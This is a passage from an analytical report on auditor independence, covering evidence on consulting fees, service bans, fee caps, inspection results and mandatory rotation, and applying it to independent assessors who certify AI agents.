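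When Habib used total fees instead of the fee ratio, the overall correlation fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant. Investors still reacted negatively, with a correlation of 0.04. The sign reversed for earnings management, with companies that paid their auditor more in total showing slightly less of it. If dependence on a client's money strongly influenced auditors, the effect should have appeared at least as clearly with total fees as with the ratio.

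The interval around the overall figure is too narrow because it assumes that all 42 studies estimate the same underlying correlation. Habib's own test firmly rejects that assumption. A standard method that lets the true correlation vary between studies, applied to his published figures, gives an average of about 0.035, with an interval of roughly 0.017 to 0.053.

Some of Habib's entries are also questionable. Three of the 14 studies of audit opinions measured shareholder votes on the auditor, which indicate what investors thought. Without them, that group's average falls from 0.03 to about 0.02. Habib counts a British study by Antle and colleagues as evidence of harm, but Quick and colleagues list it as finding better audits where consulting fees were higher. Habib also counts two large studies, by Fargher and Jiang and by Ghosh and colleagues, as evidence of harm, but Quick and colleagues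 list them as finding no significant effect of the fee ratio. Reversing the sign of the British result and setting the other two to zero would reduce Habib's overall average to about 0.01. The correlation is small in all of these calculations.

### The meaning of a correlation of 0.02

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. A correlation of 0.02 gives 0.0004, so variation in consulting fees accounts for about 0.04% of the variation in reporting quality.

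If half of all companies had high fee ratios and half of all accounts were poor, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that 51% of the high-fee companies had poor accounts, compared with 49% of the others. Fees would be almost useless for predicting which company had a bad audit.

The same correlation can matter more when the failure is rare and expensive. If only 5% of companies had seriously wrong accounts, the rates would be about 5.4% in the high-fee group and 4.6% in the other. Among 10,000 companies split evenly between the two groups, the high-fee group would have about 44 more failures. This calculation assumes the correlation is causal, which the studies cannot establish.

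Poor measurement can also hide a larger effect. If a stand-in has a correlation of only 0.2 with true audit quality, and its errors are unrelated to fees, a true correlation of 0.1 between fees and audit quality would appear in the data as 0.02. Nobody knows how closely the stand-ins track true quality, so the small average does not set a firm upper limit on the harm.

Fee studies also measure only the net effect of consulting, which may both teach an auditor something useful and make the auditor less willing to object. Quick and colleagues raise the possibility that the knowledge matters most when consulting is modest and the financial tie matters most when it is extensive. A study that fits one straight line through all the companies could then find no effect, even if the largest consulting contracts reduced audit quality.

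### Studies by type of service

The fee ratio mixes self-review with financial dependence. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined types of service separately, using confidential figures for six categories of fees from six of the seven largest audit firms. They matched each company that had restated accounts between 1995 and 2000 with a company of similar size in the same industry that had the same auditor but had not restated. In an interim report to the SEC, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2003) had data on 382 restating companies and 443 others.

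Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and the fees companies paid for financial information system design or internal audits. Both services can lead auditors to check their own firm's work, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans both. Companies that paid more for tax services restated less often. Those that paid more for unspecified services restated somewhat more often, but that category is too vague to reveal whether any self-review took place. Larger companies accounted for most of these patterns.

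The result for systems design is weaker than it looks because few companies bought the service. Koh and colleagues, citing the same research, report that 5% of public companies did so in the late 1990s. In their own data from 1978 to 1980, systems work was the largest kind of consulting, at about a quarter of the total, and was associated with smaller abnormal accruals. Koh and colleagues could not rule out that companies already committed to good reporting were more likely to buy it.

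Evidence on internal audit also counts against the ban. In *Internal audit outsourcing and the risk of misleading or fraudulent financial reporting*, Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012) studied companies that had given internal audit work to their external auditor before 2002. According to Quick and colleagues, these companies had a lower risk of misleading or fraudulent accounts. Enron had the same arrangement with Andersen, so its failure was not typical of companies with that arrangement.

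An internal auditor mostly looks for faults in work done by the company's own staff, so an external auditor who takes on the job gets a second chance to find them. But the consultancy that set the refund agent's £100 spending limit would be looking for faults in its own decision.

A sharper test of self-review compares one service with the part of the accounts it affects. Choudhary, Koester and Pawlewicz (2013) tested whether buying tax services from the auditor is associated with more or less reliable figures in the company's tax account. Results from studies of this kind conflict. Among the studies Quick and colleagues list, Gleason and Mills found that companies buying tax services from their auditor had more adequate reserves for tax disputes, while Carr and colleagues found that such companies had less reliable tax accruals.

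The same list includes a study of insurers by Gaver and Paterson. An insurer must estimate what it will eventually pay on claims, and an auditor that sells actuarial services helps produce that estimate and then audits it. Gaver and Paterson found lower audit quality where auditors sold these services. This is one of the closest parallels to a consultancy certifying its own safeguards, because the estimate depends on judgment and its errors may not appear for years. However, the study covers only one industry, so it provides limited support for a general conclusion.

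### Fees the auditor hopes to earn

An auditor might also be lenient with a client to win future consulting work. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) tested this by comparing audit quality with the consulting fees the client paid afterwards. An auditor cannot have learned anything about the client from consulting work it has not yet done, so any harm to audit quality should reflect only lost independence.

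Quick and colleagues report that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that later bought more consulting had larger abnormal accruals. These companies were also more likely to make their main business look more profitable by relabelling ordinary costs as one-off items. Causholli and colleagues found neither pattern after the act. They found no link between consulting purchases and restatements or going-concern warnings in their data, so the harm before 2002 appeared in how companies presented their profits rather than in errors.

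A study of Spanish companies also found signs that future fees harm audit quality, although the type of service involved depended on how the researchers measured quality. They linked weaker audits to future tax work when they used audit opinions, and to other future consulting when they used restatements or profit targets. These results fit the experiment in which agents hoping for future business pushed their clients' valuations further. They also show a weakness in any fee limit that counts only current payments, because a deployer could buy only a certificate from an assessor this year while letting the assessor know that a large consulting contract was coming.

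Consulting could harm audits by taking up managers' time and attention, even if the audited client buys no consulting. Beardsley and colleagues studied how much each local office of an audit firm concentrated on consulting. Clients of offices that did more consulting restated their accounts more often, and the researchers attributed this to distraction.

### Investors and lenders

Investors seem more worried than the evidence on actual audits justifies. Researchers usually measure investors' trust with the earnings response coefficient, which is how far a share price moves for a given surprise in reported profit. If two similar companies exceed profit expectations by the same amount, and one share price rises 3% while the other rises 2%, investors apparently trust the second company's figures less. Most American studies found a weaker response at companies that paid their auditors high consulting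 fees. Francis and Ke found this in more than 16,000 observations, although the correlation Habib calculated from their results is only 0.03.

Lenders reacted similarly. Brandon, Crabtree and Maher (2004) found in *Nonaudit Fees, Auditor Independence, and Bond Ratings* that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had lower bond ratings. But adding the fees to a model that predicted ratings did not make it more accurate, so the effect had no practical importance. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that companies with higher fee ratios paid more interest on new bonds.

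These reactions have other possible explanations. A company that needs a lot of advice may be in difficulty, and investors may be responding to that. Quick and colleagues also report that people with less knowledge of accounting consider consulting by auditors more harmful. Tax services cause less concern, and some studies found that investors trusted accounts more when the auditor also did the tax work.

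Quick and colleagues conclude that bans on consulting are hard to justify as a way to improve audits but can make audits more credible. An insurer that distrusts the consultancy's certificate for the refund agent might charge a higher premium even if the testing was excellent.

### Rating agencies that sell other services

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, and their mistakes are easier to measure. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and some agencies also sell the borrower other services. Anyone can later check whether the borrower defaulted. Several agencies often rate the same company, so researchers can compare the ratings from an agency that sold it other services with those from one that did not.

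In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) used Indian data and found that rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that paid them for other services than rival agencies gave to the same companies. Companies that had paid for such services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect something favourable the agencies had learned about them.

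This is stronger evidence of bias than most audit studies offer. Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same company controls for many differences between companies, and a default does not depend on the assessor admitting a mistake. However, the study covers only one country, and a company may prefer to buy services from an agency that already thinks well of it. That preference could explain the higher ratings, but not why the companies later defaulted more often than their ratings implied.

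An AI agent's certificate resembles a rating when it predicts how the agent will behave in use. If an assessor states that the refund agent will wrongly pay no more than 1% of claims, people outside the retailer can test that prediction against its later losses, provided they can see them.

### Companies that buy consulting

Companies choose whether to buy consulting from their auditors, and those that pay high consulting fees differ from the rest in ways that also affect their accounts. For example, a company that is buying a competitor may hire its auditor to examine the target. The purchase changes the buyer's accruals, and a study may wrongly attribute that change to a lenient audit.

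How much consulting a company buys from its auditor also depends on who runs the company. *Further evidence on non-audit fees* covers large British companies from 2009 to 2015 and reports that companies with more women on their audit committees bought less consulting from their auditors. Because earlier research linked such committees to better audits, the study infers that consulting lowers audit quality. That inference is weak, since a careful committee could avoid consulting just because it might look improper. The finding is more useful as a warning about other studies, because if careful boards buy less consulting, companies with high consulting fees will have worse accounts even if the consulting does no harm.

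The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as when well-managed companies pay for better information systems. De Simone and colleagues found that American companies buying tax services from their auditor reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls. The researchers concluded that the controls had improved, although an auditor protecting a client would produce the same pattern.

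Researchers try to correct for these differences by matching similar companies, or by predicting each company's consulting fees from its size, growth and finances and then studying only the unexpected part. Neither method corrects for unrecorded differences, such as how honest the managers are. Studies that follow the same companies before and after a change in the law can correct for some of these.

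### Auditors with something to lose

The studies measured this weak average effect among auditors who faced serious penalties. In 2000, American auditors could lose their licences, face SEC charges and be sued by shareholders, and other firms reviewed their work. After 2002 they also faced government-backed inspections. Few assessors of AI agents face comparable pressure.

In the invented example of an outside firm that finds a serious fault in an AI agent, selling advice led the firm to conceal the fault when the chance of discovery was 5%, but not when it was 20%. A study of firms facing the 20% risk would therefore find no link between advisory fees and concealment, even though the fees were worth just as much to them.

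Some evidence from real audits fits this pattern. Ahmed, Dhull and Kent (2022), in *Non-audit services and auditor independence in stable and unstable economic conditions*, studied financially distressed Australian companies from 2005 to 2014. In stable conditions, higher consulting fees were associated with signs of impaired independence. The link disappeared in unstable periods. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this largely to a higher risk of lawsuits at a time of heavy regulation. Auditors may also have become more cautious because more companies were failing.

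Quick and colleagues note that most studies from the United States, Australia and New Zealand found that consulting fees had no significant effect on actual audit quality, while most British studies found that they harmed it. One possible reason is that auditors face a much lower risk of lawsuits in Britain than in the United States. But British accounting rules and company boards also differ, so the comparison cannot establish that liability is the reason.

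The same fee could therefore reduce the reliability of an AI agent's certificate more than that of an audit. If nobody rechecks the refund agent and the consultancy's contract excludes liability for fraud losses, the consultancy has little to lose by approving a weak limit. It is then in a very different position from the auditors in these studies, even if the fee ratio is similar.

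## What service bans and fee caps changed

Bans on consulting by auditors have produced little measurable improvement in audits. The best evidence comes from American limits on tax services that took effect in 2006. Two studies found no detectable improvement at companies that probably had to give up the services, while another found fewer corrected accounts among companies that had paid the most. In Europe, a cap on consulting fees reduced the fees without clearly improving audits. A similar cap on AI assessors would still let a firm certify safeguards it had designed, as long as its design fees stayed under the cap.

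### Adding a control group

Fee studies compare different companies, so they can mistake the effect of honest managers or a recent takeover for the effect of consulting. A change in the law lets researchers follow the same companies over time. They compare a treatment group, which the new rule forced to change, with a control group that it hardly affected:

effect of the rule = (treatment group after − treatment group before) − (control group after − control group before)

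Suppose 10% of the companies that lost a service had to restate their accounts before the ban and 7% did afterwards, while the rate in the control group, which lost no service, fell from 8% to 6%. The rate fell by three percentage points among the companies that lost a service and by two in the control group, so the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of one percentage point.

Comparing each group with its own past removes fixed differences between the groups, such as more honest managers in one of them. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so the estimate will be wrong if the affected companies were already changing for other reasons. It will also understate the benefit if the rule made auditors more careful with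 all their clients, because the control group would then improve too.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley bans

Congress banned the services on its list for every publicly traded American company at once, so researchers had no clean control group. They could compare companies that had bought a banned service with those that had not, but some services, such as systems design, had few buyers.

Causholli, Chambers and Payne came closest to a controlled comparison. They found a link between future consulting and flattering accounts before the act, but not after it. The ban may have removed the harmful kinds of consulting, or the act's other rules may have made auditors more careful regardless of what they hoped to sell.

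Banning external auditors from doing internal audit work may have done some harm, since companies that used their external auditor for this work had a lower risk of misleading accounts.

### The 2006 limits on tax services

The PCAOB's rules on result-based fees, aggressive tax schemes and personal tax work for executives took effect in October 2006. They are easier to study because they affected only some companies.

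The rule on aggressive schemes dealt partly with self-review. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (2025) recounts participants' concerns at a 2004 PCAOB meeting that auditors often devised a ready-made tax strategy with little input from the client's managers, told the client how to report it, and later audited the result. An AI consultancy that sold the same refund safeguards to many retailers and then certified them would be in a similar position.

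Companies publish one figure for all the tax work they buy from their auditor, so researchers can't see which companies bought the services that the PCAOB banned. Researchers instead infer it from a sharp fall in a company's tax fees when the rules arrived.

Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, compared companies whose purchases of auditors' tax services dropped significantly with companies whose purchases hardly changed. The first group showed no change relative to the second in errors in the accounts, errors in the tax figures specifically, or warnings that a company might not survive.

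Serious errors and warnings that a company may not survive are rare, so a study of them could miss a smaller improvement. The 2025 study therefore looked for signs of managed earnings, using 20,043 yearly observations of non-financial companies from 2002 to 2009. It counted a company as affected if the tax fees it paid its auditor fell by at least 75% between the last year before the rules and the first year after. These companies made up 16% of the observations. The researchers weighted the other companies to make the two groups similar in characteristics such as size, growth and debt.

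The researchers used three measures of unusual accruals and checked whether companies reported a suspiciously small rise in profit. None of the four measures changed significantly more in the affected group. The results were the same when they matched 655 affected companies with 655 similar ones, and when they counted only companies that had paid at least $100,000 or $500,000 for tax work.

In the main analysis, signs of managed earnings fell after 2006 among the unaffected companies too. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the tax rules.

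Notbohm and Valencia (2021), in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions*, did find a benefit. They studied only clients of the four largest audit firms because congressional and Treasury investigations suggested that the largest firms sold most of the aggressive tax schemes. They counted a client as affected if it had paid at least $100,000 for tax work and then cut that spending by at least 75%. Compared with the control group, these clients became less likely to restate their accounts and more likely to receive a survival warning after the rules took effect.

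*The Effect of the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditor-Provided Tax Services* also found fewer restatements among companies that bought less tax help from their auditors. However, those companies had larger unexplained gaps between the profit they reported to investors and their taxable income, which researchers treat as a sign of aggressive tax planning. They may have bought the same kind of advice from another firm.

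| Study | Companies counted as affected | Measure of quality | Change relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennox | Large drop in tax services from the auditor | Errors in accounts, survival warnings | None detected |
| Notbohm and Valencia | Big Four clients with tax fees of at least $100,000 that fell by at least 75% | Restatements, survival warnings | Fewer restatements, more warnings |
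| *The Effect of the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditor-Provided Tax Services* | Companies that cut tax services after the rules | Restatements, gap between reported and taxable profit | Fewer restatements, larger gap |
| *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* | Tax fees fell by at least 75% | Four signs of managed earnings | None detected |

### Why the results differ

Lennox's treatment group probably included many companies that had never bought a banned service and cut their tax spending for other reasons. If only a quarter of the group had bought one, and the ban lowered those companies' restatement rate by four percentage points, the average for the whole group would fall by only one point, which is much harder to detect. Notbohm and Valencia used a narrower group, which should contain a larger share of actual buyers. They also found that restatements fell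 more where tax fees had been higher, as one would expect if the banned services had caused restatements.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 study also tested Big Four clients with tax fees of at least $100,000 and still found no change. The choice of measure may matter, because the rules might have prevented a few serious errors, which lead to restatements, without affecting how companies reported profits in an ordinary year.

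There are also reasons to doubt the benefit. Notbohm and Valencia report that the affected companies had restated more often than others before the rules, and a group with an unusually bad record often improves without any intervention. The increase in survival warnings also shrank as tax fees rose. Notbohm and Valencia suggest that companies close to failure have little use for expensive tax advice, which is plausible but was not their main prediction. Their results held only partly when they used a different method to account for the quality of internal controls.

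Together, the four studies are consistent with either a small benefit among the biggest buyers of tax services or no benefit. They also weaken the main argument against the rules, which is that auditors learn about their clients by selling them these services. If auditors had learned a great deal this way, audits should have become worse when the sales stopped, but none of the studies found that they did.

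### The other reforms after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did more than restrict the services auditors could sell. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their company's accounts and faced criminal penalties if they knowingly certified false ones. Managers had to report on their internal controls, and auditors of larger companies had to check those reports. The Act also gave investors longer to sue for securities fraud, and the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms. The remaining firms had also just seen Andersen collapse after a scandal.

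Under the economic decision rule, a ban on consulting reduces what an auditor loses by being honest, while inspections and lawsuits raise the expected penalty for concealment. Congress adopted both kinds of measures at about the same time, so any improvement after Enron could have come from either.

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) separated the effect of inspections from that of the consulting bans. The PCAOB's oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors visited that auditor, but the bans did not follow this schedule. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under public oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors' trust is only indirect evidence of better audits, but the timing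 points to oversight rather than the bans as the cause.

Few AI assessors face inspections like the PCAOB's. A government that copied only the American ban on consulting would leave out inspections, the reform with stronger evidence behind it.

### Inspection results

PCAOB inspectors examine some of each large firm's audits. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct.

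Among the Big Four, the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. America's bans on consulting stayed largely the same throughout, so other causes must explain most of these changes.

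*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025. At Deloitte, they found three with serious deficiencies, all related to revenue testing (PCAOB, 2026).

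### Better audits or a softer inspector

The sudden drop in 2025 led to a dispute over what the PCAOB had measured. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Big Four's rate fell from 20% to 8%. It would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% if the trend from 2023 to 2024 had. The article puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000.

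That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but only if the audits from both years are comparable. Ho and Flook point out that inspectors choose some audits at random but most because the audits look risky. A change in how inspectors chose audits could therefore lower the rate even if the firms' work and the inspectors' standards stayed the same.

The evidence of leniency is mostly circumstantial. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB published the six reports together on 13 August 2026, but they carried three different dates between 21 May and 22 July. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps such challenges secret. Enforcement had also weakened. The PCAOB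 brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

The audit firms credit their own work. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The timing also suggests that new board members did not create the whole improvement. They took office in February 2026, but the acting chair had already reported fewer serious flaws in September 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). His figures were preliminary, though, and political pressure on the PCAOB had begun before then.

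In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported that audits had improved at a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Because the report is the PCAOB's own, it cannot settle whether the PCAOB has become too lenient. In an international survey of audit regulators, however, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

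Some of the improvement is probably real, because it began before the change of leadership and the two smaller firms improved too. The next few years may make it clearer how much is real, by showing whether companies have to correct the accounts that passed inspection in 2025. Even the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a comprehensive measure of a firm's quality.

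The PCAOB doesn't depend on audit firms for fees, but people can reasonably suspect it of favouring those firms because politicians control its board and budget. A public body that inspected AI assessors would also need protection from political pressure.

### Europe's bans and its 70% cap

The EU's 2016 reform banned auditors from providing some services to their audit clients and capped fees for permitted services at 70% of the average audit fee. Consulting by auditors fell, as the EU intended. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019), in *EU Statutory Audit Reform*, found that it fell more where consulting fees had been higher relative to the audit fee. The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), written by outside consultants, counted 234 companies above the 70% level in 2015. By 2018 more than half of them had fallen below it, but another 84 had risen above it, so the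 total was at most 200.

Those 84 companies were not necessarily breaking the law. Audit Analytics' *Non-Audit Services Fee Cap* quotes the regulation, which applies the cap once an auditor has supplied other services "for a period of three or more consecutive financial years". For most companies, the first such period under the new rules ended in 2019. Many companies cut their fees before they had to, and most of those in the Commission's study also adopted internal limits stricter than the law.

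There is much less evidence on audit quality. Willekens and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether audits had improved. In the Commission's study, members of companies' audit committees believed that the limits had made auditors much more independent and audits somewhat better. Committee members see an auditor's work more closely than most outsiders do, but they chose the auditor, so they have a reason to think well of it.

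Investors seem to have welcomed the reform. *European market reaction to audit reforms* estimated from share prices around events leading up to it that the proposals added about €109 billion to the value of European companies. The gains came from the ban on services and the limit on fees, and were greatest at companies whose reported earnings were least reliable. But the proposals emerged during the eurozone debt crisis, when other news was also moving share prices, and investors were reacting to what they expected rather than to observed improvements in audits. The result fits the fee studies, in which consulting worried investors more than it measurably harmed audits.

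### Relabelled work and fewer choices

A company can comply with a cap on the ratio of consulting fees to audit fees without buying less consulting. It can pay more for the audit, since every extra €100 in audit fees eventually allows another €70 of consulting, or it can ask the auditor to relabel some consulting as audit work. Willekens and colleagues found that average audit costs rose modestly after the reform. They attributed the rise to longer audits and the difficulty of auditing multinational groups, so it is not evidence of relabelling. Still, readers can't tell from published fee totals whether an hour of work belonged to the audit or to a consulting project.

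The rules also limit which firms a company can hire. A bank that buys banned services from two of the Big Four can't appoint either as its auditor unless it first ends those contracts. The Commission's study found that the fee cap had reduced competition for at least some companies. Smaller audit firms gained a little business after the reform, according to Willekens and colleagues, but the European market overall remained about as concentrated as before.

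Britain has gone further than the EU. According to Quick and colleagues, auditors of British listed companies, banks and insurers may sell those clients only audit-related services and reports that the law requires. Britain's regulator also told the Big Four to run their audit and consulting practices separately by June 2024, though both can remain in the same firm. Separate management might reduce the pressure on auditors to please a consulting client, but the firm's owners still benefit from both contracts.

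### Limits on dependence on one client

The 70% cap compares two fees from the same client, so it does not measure how much the audit firm depends on that client. An auditor with only one client could comply by selling it no consulting, and would still go out of business if it lost the contract.

Other rules address this kind of dependence by comparing all the fees from one client with the audit firm's total income. The thresholds below come from the EU regulation and the international ethics code for accountants.

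| Rule | Threshold | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| EU, listed companies, banks and insurers | One client supplies over 15% of the firm's fees for three years running | The client's audit committee considers a review by another auditor, and may keep the firm for at most two more years if the share stays above 15% |
| Ethics code, public interest entities | Over 15% for two years running | The firm considers an outside review before it gives its opinion, and normally resigns after five years |
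| Ethics code, other audit clients | Over 30% for five years running | The firm considers an outside review |

These rules give a growing firm time to find more clients. The ethics code also warns auditors about earning a large share of a client's fees from other services, but sets no numerical cap on that share.

### A 70% cap on an AI assessor

In the earlier invented example, an outside firm finds a serious fault in an AI agent that it is certifying. The firm makes $0.2m a year from the assessment and another $0.6m from $1.5m of advisory work. It expects to lose $1.27m by reporting the fault and $0.5m by concealing it, so it conceals the fault.

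Suppose the assessment fee is $1.2m a year. A 70% cap would allow $0.84m of advisory work, on which the firm would earn about $0.34m. Its total profit from the client would be $0.54m a year, worth about $1.70m over four years at the same discount rate. Reporting the fault raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, so the expected loss from reporting it falls to $0.85m. That is more than $0.5m, so the firm still conceals the fault.

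| Rule | Advisory fees allowed | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from concealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.5m | $1.27m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| 70% cap | $0.84m | $0.85m | $0.5m | Conceal |
| 20% cap | $0.24m | $0.47m | $0.5m | Report |
| No advisory work | None | $0.32m | $0.5m | Report |

In this example, a cap changes the firm's decision only if it is below about 24%. The right cap depends heavily on the chance of discovery. For honesty to be the cheaper choice, that chance would have to exceed about 13% without a cap, or 8.5% with a 70% cap. A regulator can therefore allow more advisory work if it rechecks many certificates, but would need a very low cap if it rechecks few.

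Relabelling could defeat the cap. The deployer pays the firm $2.7m a year in total. If they described $0.39m of the advisory work as part of the assessment, the fees would comply with a 70% cap, but the firm would have just as much to lose by being honest.

Europe's fee cap takes effect only after three years, and a deployer might replace its AI agent long before then, so a cap on AI assessors would have to apply from the first contract. It would also have to count consulting that the assessor has arranged but not started, because the prospect of that work can influence a verdict. And it should cover the assessor's sister companies. Europe's cap applies to fees that the audit firm itself earns, so a deployer under a similar rule could buy consulting from a related company.

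No cap of this kind would stop self-review. Suppose the consultancy in the refund example charged £20,000 to set the £100 limit and £100,000 to certify the agent. The design fee would be 20% of the certification fee, well within a 70% cap, and the consultancy could still certify its own work.

### A 15% limit on revenue from one client

To keep every client below 15% of its revenue, an AI assessor would need at least seven clients, since six equal clients would each account for about 16.7%. It would need more if some clients were much larger than others. A new specialist assessor with three deployers as clients would be far over the limit. To stay below the ethics code's 30% threshold, an assessor would need at least four equal clients.

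A global consultancy could easily meet a cap on the share of its revenue that comes from one client. It could sell a deployer $10m of advice, certify the deployer's agents, and still get well under 1% of its revenue from that client. Enron was an equally small part of Andersen's worldwide business. On its own, a cap based on the whole firm's revenue would exclude many specialists that sell no advice and admit the firms most likely to have helped build the agent. Measuring revenue by local office would better show how much large firms depend on a client, but it would make the rule even harder for small firms to meet.

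Even seven clients may be too few for reputation to keep an assessor honest. Suppose all clients are equally profitable, reporting a fault raises the chance of losing one client by 50 percentage points, and discovery of a concealed fault would drive away all the others. With six other clients, reporting the fault is more profitable than concealing it only if the chance of discovery is above 50% ÷ 6, or about 8%. If the chance is 5%, the assessor needs more than ten other clients, which would require a fee cap of about 9% rather than 15%.

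A lower limit would make it even harder for new assessors to start. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly, so a strict limit from the start could work against another part of their proposal. Regulators could phase the limit in, as the ethics code does by allowing several years above the threshold, and require outside reviews of the assessor's work in the meantime. The limit would also matter less if the deployer couldn't dismiss its assessor. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment had less reason to please any one factory because they were assigned at random and paid from a central fund.

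### Choosing between a cap and a ban

In the worked example, banning all advisory work makes the assessor honest, while a 70% cap does not. A ban is also easier to check, because a regulator only has to find out whether the assessor sold advice, not how much of each fee was for the assessment. But a ban would not be enough if the penalty for concealment were small, because an assessor might still conceal problems for fear of losing the assessment fee.

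The main drawback of a ban is lost expertise. The 2025 study of tax services cites earlier research that found benefits from letting auditors do tax work. Paterson and Valencia found fewer restatements at companies that regularly bought tax services from their auditor. Robinson found that auditors who earned more from tax work were more likely to warn of trouble before a client went bankrupt. In both studies, the companies had chosen how much tax work to buy from their auditor, so careful management could explain the results. Both studies also covered a wider range of tax work than the PCAOB banned in 2006, so the lack of measurable harm from that ban doesn't prove that a broader one would be harmless.

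Suppose an assessor that also advises the deployer finds 60% of an agent's serious faults, while one that sells no advice, and so has less expertise, finds 50% and reports them all. A ban on selling advice would then increase the number of faults reported only if the adviser concealed more than a sixth of what it found. The fee studies suggest that most auditors conceal much less than that, but those auditors faced inspections and lawsuits.

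A separate assessor can get some of the knowledge in other ways. A contract can require the deployer to hand over its adviser's design documents and test results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an assessor without all the necessary skills hire subcontractors or join with other organisations. Consultants who designed the safeguards could explain them to such a group without writing its tests or signing its conclusions. The deployer would pay more, however, because two firms would have to learn the same system.

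The drawbacks of a ban depend on how much it covers. A ban on assessing one's own designs would stop the consultancy from certifying the £100 limit, but the consultancy could still assess another retailer's agent or advise the same retailer on something unrelated, such as warehouse leases. A ban on all other work for the same deployer would also remove the financial temptation, but the evidence that this temptation matters is weaker. The wider ban is easier to justify where nobody rechecks certificates and where several qualified assessors are available.

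Either ban would need a clear boundary between assessment and advice. An assessor must be able to tell the retailer that a fraudster can get around the limit with thirty claims of £90, because that is a test result. But if the assessor also recommends a daily limit of £200 per customer and the retailer adopts it, the assessor will be judging its own advice at the next certification.

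## Mandatory rotation of auditors

A fee cap limits what an assessor can earn from a client each year, but not how many years the assessor can stay. Mandatory rotation limits the years, either for the partner who leads the audit or for the whole audit firm. American studies found that changing the partner is cheap but makes little difference to audits, while studies in China found a benefit. Firm rotation costs more, and most studies found no clear improvement, although Italian auditors did become stricter in the years before they had to leave. For AI agents, paying a second assessor to repeat some of the tests would often achieve more than rotation.

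### Arguments for and against

An auditor who has dealt with the same managers for years may trust them too readily. A new auditor has neither those ties nor past decisions to defend. An auditor who must soon leave also has few future fees to lose, and knows that a competitor will go through its files. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, quotes a remark from a 2011 PCAOB paper that Andersen and Enron would have had a very different relationship if Andersen had known in 1996 that Peat Marwick would replace it in 1997.

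Opponents reply that new auditors know less about the client and miss more. Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an American audit firm's work for a company. In Italy, 58% of the penalties that the markets regulator imposed on audit partners from 1992 to 2004 concerned an auditor's first three years with a client, though those years made up only 39% of the cases that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied. But inexperience may not be the cause. In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey point out that companies with aggressive accounting change auditors more often, and that auditors tend to drop such clients.

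Changing audit firms also costs money and narrows the company's choice, because some of the other firms may have sold it consulting that disqualifies them. The outgoing firm becomes free to sell the company such consulting, which gives the firm a reason to leave on good terms. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) quotes DeFond and Zhang's warning that a company might use a mandatory change to find a more lenient auditor without attracting attention.

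### Incentives near the end of a term

In the earlier invented example, an outside firm that both assesses and advises a deployer conceals a serious fault in the deployer's AI agent. If the firm has four years left, a 50-percentage-point rise in its chance of dismissal would cost it more than the $0.5m it expects to lose by concealing the fault.

Suppose a rotation rule leaves the firm only one more year. That year's profit of $0.8m is worth $0.73m today at the same 10% discount rate. The expected loss from reporting is then $0.36m, so the firm reports the fault.

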